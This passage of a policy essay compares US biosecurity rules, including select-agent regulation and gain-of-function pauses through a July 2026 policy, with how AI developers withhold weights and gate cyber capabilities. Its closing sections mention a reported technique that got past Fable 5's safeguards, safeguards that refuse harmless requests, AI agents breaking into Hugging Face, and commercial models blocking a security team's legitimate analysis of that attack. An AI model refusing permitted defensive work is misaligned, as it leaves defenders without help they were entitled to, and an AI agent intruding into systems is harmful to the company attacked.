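Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for signs of this harm in the scientific literature. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia but is not a select agent.

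Much of the predicted damage did not appear. The number of papers per year rose, as did the number of authors and the rate at which new authors joined. More organisations took part, and they collaborated more. Research spread to more places, although critics had expected a few well-guarded institutions to become gatekeepers. Military laboratories working with live pathogens also collaborated more than before.

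Dias and colleagues found two negative effects. Authors left anthrax and Ebola research more often than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The larger effect was a drop in papers published per million dollars of American research funding. The last two columns of the table convert these figures into cost per paper.

| Organism | Papers per $1m, before 2002 | Papers per $1m, after 2002 | Cost per paper, before | Cost per paper, after |
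|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

The paper describes this as roughly a two- to five-fold increase in the cost of select agent research. That range matches the raw changes for Ebola and anthrax, but papers on *Klebsiella*, which faced no new security rules, also became about 1.5 times as expensive. If the same trend affected all three organisms, it leaves an increase of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola unexplained.

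### How much of the fall the rules explain

Even the adjusted figures are hard to attribute to the rules, because *Klebsiella* research did not get the same increase in funding. *Biodefense Research Two Decades Later* (Long and Marzi, 2021) reports that American biodefence funding rose from about $700 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002. *Bioterrorism Research*, in The Scientist, reported that bioterrorism research funding at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the main civilian funder, rose from $270 million in fiscal 2002 to at least $1.5 billion the next year.

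Anthrax papers per dollar fell nearly six-fold while the number of papers rose, so funding must have grown at least about six-fold. Few fields could absorb that much money without becoming less productive per dollar. Suppose a field with $10 million publishes 170 papers a year, and then receives $100 million and publishes 300. Its papers per million dollars have fallen from 17 to 3, the same drop as for anthrax, even though nobody has imposed a rule.

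Some of the money also went into preparing for research. *Biological Research Laboratories*, from GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes NIAID programmes to build new high-containment laboratories. NIAID also set up 11 regional research centres, which involved nearly 500 lead scientists at almost 300 institutions. The National Academies noted in 2009 that most of these scientists were new to biodefence. Newcomers need time to train staff and learn methods before they publish, and some will try a well-funded field and leave. The boom could therefore have caused the higher turnover. Morse suggests that some of the authors who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

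He also points out that Dias and colleagues did not account for the kind of research. Experiments on animals in high containment are expensive, and universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. A shift towards developing vaccines would lower the ratio too. Tests for regulatory approval might produce a usable drug but few papers. In *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012) explain that these tests need more staff and documentation than basic research and compete with it for laboratory space.

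The difference between the falls for anthrax and Ebola does not show whether the rules were responsible. Although the same laws might be expected to produce similar falls, Ebola researchers already worked in the most secure laboratories, where new security rules would add less. Anthrax may also have received a larger share of the new money after the letters.

Interviews support the view that the rules caused some of the harm. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that some researchers said paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that money was being spent on cameras, guards and walls. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers reported paying for security upgrades out of research funds. This is good evidence that the rules took time and money from research, but none of these studies separated that effect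 from the effects of the boom. The rules alone probably added much less than the adjusted 3.7-fold increase for anthrax. A comparison with anthrax research in Germany might narrow the range, since Germany kept its existing biosafety laws after 2001 and did not pass new security legislation.

### Costs inside laboratories

In a 2018 project sponsored by the US Air Force Academy, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues examined later versions of the rules, after the first surge of money had passed. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, they interviewed people at universities, companies, and public health and veterinary laboratories about what they had given up to comply with the 2012 and 2017 revisions.

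Checking and assessing one person for Tier 1 access could cost more than $2,000. The FBI check took one to a few months for American citizens and much longer for foreigners, so some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners. One researcher estimated that administration took 20 to 25% of his time, and graduate degrees in the field took one or two years longer than average. Universities that still hired researchers to study tuberculosis, which also needs high containment but is not a select agent, had hired few or none to study select agents. As with *Klebsiella*, this suggests that the expense of working with dangerous microbes was only part of the problem.

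A 2017 rule shows that costs can exceed what regulators literally require. Military laboratories had sent out anthrax samples that were supposed to be dead but might not have been, so regulators told laboratories to keep records proving that their methods for killing pathogens worked. The rule did not require new experiments, but most laboratories had to do them to produce the records. The experiments cost each institution from about $100,000 to several million dollars, usually out of research money. Nearly a year later, several virus laboratories were still waiting for approval of their methods.

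The clearest example of lost defensive work concerns SARS, a coronavirus that caused an international outbreak in 2003. When regulators added it to the list in 2012, many researchers closed their SARS programmes and moved to unlisted pathogens. Seven years later a related coronavirus caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Berger and colleagues wrote before the pandemic and did not count the departures or the projects lost, so their work does not show whether the listing delayed vaccines. Interest in SARS may also have been declining, because the outbreak was long over.

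Some veterinary laboratories also stopped offering tests for select agents, partly because they feared penalties for paperwork errors during an outbreak. That could delay the discovery of an attack or a natural epidemic, which is the kind of harm Casadevall and Relman had in mind. Vaccine companies adapted more easily by paying contract laboratories to do the regulated experiments and passing the cost on to the government, which already funded most of the work. This displacement probably didn't make the work more dangerous, since the contract laboratories followed the same rules.

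The National Academies reported 388 registered institutions in September 2009. By the end of 2016 there were 276, a drop of 29%. Forty-three institutions withdrew in 2015 and 2016. Their reasons included avoiding administrative work, changing research focus and transferring work elsewhere, so the rules don't explain every withdrawal. A regulator might count some of the fall as a success, because fewer sites means fewer places where a pathogen could be stolen.

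Berger and colleagues call their findings illustrative because they spoke to a limited number of people and could not measure how common each problem was. They also looked at a 2014 policy that required institutions to review dual-use research on 15 agents. Apart from staff time, its costs were minor at most institutions, many of which already did such reviews. Rules about buildings and staff vetting seem to cost much more than these reviews.

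### Lost collections and slower exchange

Casadevall and Imperiale (2010), in *Destruction of Microbial Collections in Response to Select Agent and Toxin List*, used a questionnaire to check rumours that laboratories had destroyed samples because of the rules, and confirmed at least 13 cases. A destroyed collection may be irreplaceable. Old strains help scientists trace how a pathogen has changed, and investigators can compare them with a strain from an attack.

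Thirteen is a minimum and does not measure the samples' value. Morse adds that regulators tried to find new homes for unwanted collections, and that poorly funded collections had also disappeared before the rules. Still, regulators could have reduced this loss cheaply by paying for storage before the registration deadline.

The evidence on foreign partnerships is mixed. Papers with both American and foreign authors became more common in Ebola research, although Grant's article reported a decline for both Ebola and anthrax. Such papers became less common only in anthrax research without live, virulent bacteria. This is odd if the rules caused the decline, because they should have affected that research least. Perhaps foreign partners wanted to avoid anything to do with anthrax, or American researchers with new funding needed them less.

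Co-authorship can also continue while the exchange of samples slows. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the army's infectious disease institute, had waited nine months for a virus sample from a German laboratory. The sample came from an American soldier who had died of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever. She partly blamed foreign laws modelled on the American ones, and the army had its own extra rules.

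In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the controls. Many also feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

### Whether the rules reduced theft

Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories sent regulators 727 reports of lost or released select agents and none of theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss, a fungus that went missing in one of 3,412 transfers, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it. Of the 727 reports, 639 concerned releases. The Scientist's *Dude, Where's My SARS?* reported 11 laboratory infections over the same period, none of them fatal or passed to other people.

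This record is reassuring about security but is weak evidence that the rules caused it. Laboratories did not file comparable reports before the laws, and theft may have been very rare anyway. If thefts would have occurred once a decade on average without the rules, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing none in seven years. Attacks are rarer still. Bioterrorism killed no Americans in the twentieth century, according to World Politics Review's *The Threat of Bioterrorism, Real and Imagined*, and the anthrax letters killed five. Inventories can also miss a theft, because someone with access could take a trace of bacteria and grow more without removing a vial.

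The individual cases are more informative. The 1996 law closed the route Harris used by barring suppliers from sending plague bacteria to unregistered customers. A check for criminal convictions would probably not have stopped a long-serving army scientist. The Tier 1 assessments are meant to address that threat, but no comparable case shows whether they work.

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* warns that the United States can only partly reduce the risk of a weapon coming from a laboratory unless other countries adopt similar rules. The select agent rules also leave a gap for synthetic DNA. They cover complete viral genomes that can produce an infectious virus, but not shorter dangerous sequences, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis from April 2026. Someone able to assemble a pathogen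 from these sequences would not need to steal a sample from a registered laboratory.

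## Pauses on experiments that enhance viruses

The select agent rules mostly govern who may keep a dangerous pathogen, not whether a registered laboratory should make it more dangerous. American officials have tried to settle the second question several times since 2011. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and most of it is uncontroversial. The disputed experiments make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually so that scientists can learn what a natural strain might become.

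### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

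In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked both journals to print the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not enforce the request, but the journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to send the full versions only to people who needed them, such as health authorities in countries where the virus was circulating. Nobody found a way to do this, which would have required deciding who qualified and then stopping all those readers from passing the details on.

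The board reversed itself in March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Members now thought the data would not immediately help anyone cause harm and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier had also made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The Dutch government made him get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

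The dispute delayed the papers by about half a year, but they were eventually published in full. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September 2011, so other experts knew that such a virus was possible before the board asked for any cuts. Restricting publication once a paper reaches a journal may be too late.

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to such experiments. The halt lasted about a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that in February 2013, a month after it ended, the American government issued new policies for work on H5N1 and other pathogens. Laboratories with American funding had to wait for these policies before resuming.

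### The funding pause of 2014

Accidents at federal laboratories led to the next halt. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014), a briefing for Congress, reports that officials had found undeclared pathogens in insecure rooms and workers who might have been exposed without protection. On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better able to spread between them through the air.

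NIAID, the NIH institute that pays for most such research, sent letters to at least 14 institutions working under 18 grants or contracts. Those 18 equal just under 2% of the 1,008 grants NIAID issued in fiscal 2013, and the true share was probably lower, because NIAID was also still paying for grants from earlier years. In official answers published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that the 18 were a first count of projects that might qualify, and that scientists and officials were still reviewing them experiment by experiment. Some projects lost only a few experiments. Contractors had to stop at once, but scientists with existing grants were only asked to pause.

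The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Surveillance and tests of natural strains could continue unless researchers expected them to make a virus more dangerous. But the pause covered every influenza virus, including seasonal strains, and Shea notes that scientists were concerned a ban could cover modifying seasonal viruses for vaccine research.

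The best-known complaint came from Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina. The pause interrupted his work on a mouse model of MERS, a disease first identified in 2012 that kills about a third of diagnosed patients. Ordinary mice do not get sick from MERS, so scientists lacked a cheap animal for testing vaccines and drugs. The pause covered Baric's work because adapting a virus to mice makes it more harmful to a mammal, though not necessarily to people.

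The pause delayed defensive work, though probably not for long. When it ended, Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said that it had halted 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Baric's group published a mouse model of MERS in 2016, and other teams avoided part of the problem by altering the mouse instead of the virus. Nobody seems to have estimated how many months of delay the pause caused. MERS still had no licensed vaccine years later, but companies have little reason to finish a vaccine for a disease with so few patients.

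Officials had planned to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but they took 38 months. Projects without exemptions remained halted throughout that time.

### Whether safer methods would serve

Supporters say these experiments help with surveillance and vaccines. If scientists know which genetic changes let bird flu spread between mammals, health officials can look for those changes in samples from birds and farms. The CDC uses genetic markers as one of its criteria for ranking new influenza viruses, and when H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, laboratories checked samples for changes linked to infection in mammals.

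But many of those markers come from comparing natural strains, which requires no enhancement. Critics add that the same change may have different effects in different strains, and that officials sample too few animals to catch a dangerous virus early. The 2009 influenza pandemic began with a pig virus that nobody had been monitoring. It is hard to name an outbreak that officials stopped because of a marker from one of the disputed experiments. The experiments have probably made samples somewhat easier to interpret, which is a much smaller benefit than predicting a pandemic.

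How much this research helps vaccine development depends on the experiment. Manufacturers need influenza strains that grow well in eggs or cells, and producing one is a gain of function in the broad sense. This work is clearly useful, but critics do not want to stop it, because the strains are normally weakened. The evidence of benefit is weakest for making a virus transmissible in order to design a vaccine against it, since vaccine makers can usually work from the natural strain. Mouse models like Baric's fall somewhere in between.

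The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other critics argue that safer methods would answer most of the same questions. Scientists can study single viral proteins, model changes on a computer, or compare existing strains. The 2014 pause did not cover these methods. Supporters of the experiments reply that several genes together determine how a virus spreads, so scientists eventually have to test their predictions in a whole virus. That is a fair point, but it does not show that what they would learn is worth the risk. In 2014 the government called the benefits "presumptive" and wanted them compared with those of safer approaches. Two years later its advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review.

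Estimates of that risk differ enormously. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated that each year of work on transmissible, virulent influenza in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a 1% to 10% chance of starting one. Fouchier replied that his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

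Even the low end of the first estimate, once in 10,000 years, is more than three million times as frequent as Fouchier's. Lipsitch and Inglesby used accident records from many laboratories, some less secure than the one in Rotterdam. Fouchier multiplied together the effects of his own safeguards, which greatly understates the risk if a single mistake can defeat several of them at once. The 2014 accidents, some of them at the CDC, are a reason to distrust such small estimates, but they do not establish the higher one. The expected harm, H in the earlier ledger, is therefore uncertain by a factor of millions. Whether a few months' delay to a mouse model seems trivial or unjustified depends on which estimate one believes.

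### Disputes over which projects count

The NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017, when the government adopted a review process for a narrower group of experiments. The official test has changed again since then.

| Rule | Pathogens covered | What brings a project under it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Researchers can reasonably expect more harm or airborne spread in mammals |
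| 2017 review | Potential pandemic pathogens | Researchers can reasonably expect an enhanced pathogen that is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | The work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society |

American-funded research in Wuhan shows how much the pause's coverage depended on its wording. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses and passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the planned experiments fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they did not, because the bat viruses were only distant relatives of SARS and nobody had shown that they infected people. The NIH accepted this, on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus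 grew more than ten times as well as the original.

In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. The NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth said it had included the data in a 2018 report.

Critics such as Senator Rand Paul and the molecular biologist Richard Ebright argued that making a virus more harmful to mice was a gain of function, and that officials who denied funding such work were misleading the public. Anthony Fauci, who then led NIAID, told Congress that the NIH had not funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, because the experiments did not meet the official definition. In 2024 Lawrence Tabak, the NIH's principal deputy director, testified that the agency had funded it in the generic sense of the term but not in the regulated sense. Both sides could therefore be right about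 the experiment, since they were using different definitions. The critics still have a point about the rule, which depended on what researchers expected and gave little weight to what they found.

None of this establishes where COVID-19 came from. Huxiu notes that some people think scientists had altered the virus, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. The NIH says the viruses studied under its grant were too different from the pandemic virus to have become it, but that does not rule out an accident with another virus. EcoHealth's grant began in June 2014, four months before the pause, so the pause did not push this work to China, although people sometimes suggest it did.

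In 2022, Boston University scientists combined parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus, and the hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice. The university called this a loss of function, since the original strain had killed all the mice infected with it. Critics compared the hybrid with Omicron, the other variant, which had killed none. Either comparison was defensible, so a definition of "enhanced" viruses has to specify which virus they are compared with. University officials also said that the study fell outside the rules because it had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

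The pandemic also weakened the case for covering only the deadliest viruses. COVID-19 kills only a tiny fraction of the people it infects, and critics took this as a reason to oversee a broader set of viruses (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). New rules issued in May 2024 extended special review to more experiments but were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The rules were due to take effect a year later, but a new president intervened first.

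### The 2025 order and the suspended grants

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). In it he accused the Biden administration of overseeing dangerous gain-of-function research too loosely at home and of funding risky research in China. Two days later the NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June the NIH (2025) ended support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and said it would suspend other projects that met the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

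By the end of July the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 of them were for tuberculosis research, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV. An NIH letter to the White House listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. The first list, in 2014, contained 18 projects on three airborne viruses that could cause pandemics. Tuberculosis also spreads through the air, but slowly, and antibiotics usually cure it. Strains that resist those drugs are more dangerous, which may be why reviewers flagged some of the work. The NIH also stopped several projects that studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly. The expected harm from such projects is small, and stopping them holds back defensive research.

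Part of the explanation is a disagreement inside the NIH about who should apply the definition. NIAID staff listed the projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged did not. In a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH called that judgement inappropriate and said that its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered staff to submit the full list. Pausing everything that might qualify makes sense for a few weeks while reviewers sort the cases, but it becomes harmful to research when the sorting takes more than a year.

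Reactions to the order were mixed. Even Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter oversight, supported it only cautiously, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other experts called its wording vague and too broad. ASM (2025), the American microbiologists' society, wrote to the NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were hampering the development of treatments and diagnostic tests. ASM could easily find affected projects, but its members depend on these grants, and no independent count of the lost work exists.

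### The policy of July 2026

The order promised a permanent policy, which the U.S. Government issued in July 2026. The policy replaces the 2017 and 2024 rules, drops their reliance on lists of pathogens, and also bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. An independent board reviews uncertain cases and should take no more than 90 days, or 30 in an emergency.

Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of these experiments, interprets the ban as covering work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as well as reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. He also welcomes the review of uncertain cases, because no list could include everything biologists might do.

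The two categories are hard to tell apart. Research is banned if it poses a "substantial risk" of a listed result and reviewed if it merely has the potential for one, which experts are supposed to find wherever the result has a "non-trivial likelihood". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal commentary, advises institutions to prepare defensible procedures for distinguishing them. The policy itself offers little help. It allows potentially dangerous research after review, but also defines the safety plan for such research as "not a plan on how to allow" it.

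The policy closes the gap that the Wuhan dispute exposed. It now covers any project that achieves a prohibited result, whatever the researchers expected, and they must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. But it also creates a new risk for honest scientists, because failing to recognise an unexpected result can bring the same loss of federal funding as a deliberate violation. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that scientists run experiments because they cannot predict the results. Cautious scientists might avoid the whole area. Purely computational research stays legal unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, so scientists can still use one of the safer methods that critics recommend.

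Lipsitch thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall believes the government intends to discourage infectious disease research in general. The government denies that the policy prohibits vaccines or other medical countermeasures, but the instruction for reviewers to weigh such benefits appears only in a footnote. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM says the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the research.

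How restrictive the policy becomes depends on guidance that agencies still have to write. The policy gives them two deadlines, 120 days in one passage (mid-November 2026) and 180 days in another (mid-January 2027). In November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still had the policy on its watchlist and included no NIH guidance for it, though it did include NIH guidance on DNA synthesis issued on 13 November.

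Scientists with suspended projects have to wait for that guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that flagged projects will remain paused until the agency has set its own requirements and the review board is in place. Forty projects from 2025 were still paused when the policy came out, about half of them on tuberculosis, and NIH has since suspended several more.

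## What AI developers have withheld

Governments imposed most of the limits on virus experiments, but AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to withhold. They can publish a model's methods but withhold its code, or publish both but withhold the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it without supervision. A developer that withholds them can still let people use the model online while blocking some capabilities, such as writing programs that break into computers. It can also keep its test results private, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the other limits make sense.

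### GPT-2's release in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs after being trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would not release the trained model because it worried about malicious uses. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, then released larger versions over nine months.

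| Release in 2019 | Parameters (weights) | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI's report presents the February release as the first stage of a plan. MIT Technology Review says the staged approach began in May, when OpenAI softened its earlier decision to withhold the full model.

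Others could repeat the work because OpenAI had published its method. In August 2019 two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of about the same size as the full GPT-2, which they trained using roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. Withholding the weights therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months.

OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse before it released the two largest versions of GPT-2. The fears may have been exaggerated, or the people likely to misuse the model may not have found it good enough. Misuse is also hard to detect when nobody labels text as machine-written. The delay probably did little harm to research, since scientists could study the smaller versions and OpenAI shared larger ones with partners.

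A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights, and someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The leak mattered less than it might have because the company planned to release the weights anyway.

### Less detail about methods

OpenAI later became more secretive about its methods. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size and design, its training data and the amount of computing power used to train it, citing both competition and safety.

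In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff said the company embargoed papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. The main motive appeared to be commercial. A company that wants to protect its lead has reason to hide its most useful methods whether or not they are dangerous, so such secrecy can slow other people's research without preventing much harm.

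Developers still publish a great deal about testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models has more than 200 pages, mostly about evaluations, but covers training data and methods in less than a page. Outsiders can learn what the company thinks its models can do, but not how to build one. That balance might be sensible for safety, but it also keeps the company's methods from competitors.

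### The first users of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it wanted to give the software industry time to prepare (quoted in Willison, 2026).

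Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names the launch partners, none of which is a university. They include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using it, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

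In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This brought the total to roughly 200, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme also protected people outside the partner organisations, because the partners' software is so widely used. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

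### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, nine weeks after the preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Both used the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported, but Fable 5 passed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

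A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release. To address this, it made the safeguards cautious, which meant they sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers everyone who used the model, so a security researcher could run into the safeguards every day even if a novelist never noticed them.

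After the June launch, the United States used export controls to suspend all access to both models, which cut off defenders as well. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it discussed a report of a technique that got past the safeguards. It found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had found through this technique. Even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If those tests are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep that particular capability from attackers. However, Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and one technique doesn't show what else people could have done with the model.

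The next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out on 1 September and share the same weights. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for flaws, which gives the public part of the advantage the April partners had. It still blocks riskier cyber and biology tasks and some harmless ones, though Anthropic reported fewer false alarms than with Fable 5 at launch. Mythos 5.1 relaxed the biology safeguards for vetted scientists and was due to relax the cyber safeguards for vetted security teams.

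Anthropic has also shared the results of a restricted capability without giving customers direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning tool that runs the restricted model on a customer's own code. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask the model to write an attack. IBM similarly built protection against a code-breaking method into DES while keeping the method secret. The approach works well for routine tasks like scanning code, but less well for someone investigating a live attack, who cannot know in advance which questions to ask.

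By mid-November, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.2 and was letting security teams apply for advanced cyber functions on several models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On one cybersecurity test, its general-purpose Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. A limit on one named model can therefore become outdated within weeks unless the developer also blocks the same capability in its ordinary models. Price also limits access, but it has fallen from $25 per million input tokens (the small units of text that models process) for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

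### OpenAI's tiers for defenders

OpenAI gives different users different levels of access. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) introduced two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. Applicants must prove their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the models.

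OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because OpenAI had also trained the general model to refuse them. A team that needs to test attacks therefore gains little from the Blue tier. The test is weaker evidence about other defensive work, such as code review, for which OpenAI recommends that tier.

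On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with a "critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue.

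Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI released the model itself more widely, first to organisations in the Daybreak programme on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT customers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that people could use it for tasks such as secure code review but not to create exploits.

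OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, even some with no obvious connection to security. Fortune also reported that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The company therefore chooses which defenders to trust while trying to sell to them. Without the testers' names, outsiders can't tell whether it chose the organisations that most needed the model or the most valuable customers.

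### Flaws found and defenders refused

Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2026. These discoveries protect users only once the flaws are repaired, and the June announcement did not include a total for repairs. Anthropic said that verifying, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Many partners were also using the model to write patches. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*, a less direct source, says that Mozilla credited the preview with finding more than 271 flaws in Firefox.

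In one well-documented case, OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to get past one of the browser's internal barriers. OpenAI reported the flaws through coordinated disclosure, and Google issued a fix. In August OpenAI was still working on disclosing and repairing more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system.

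These cases are evidence that early access helps defenders, but they don't show that refusing everyone else was necessary. A public release would have given the model to many more defenders, and to attackers at the same time. No existing comparison shows which group would have gained more.

Refusals hindered at least one defender during a real attack. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The team had to submit real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. The Chinese company Z.ai built it (Fortune, 2026).

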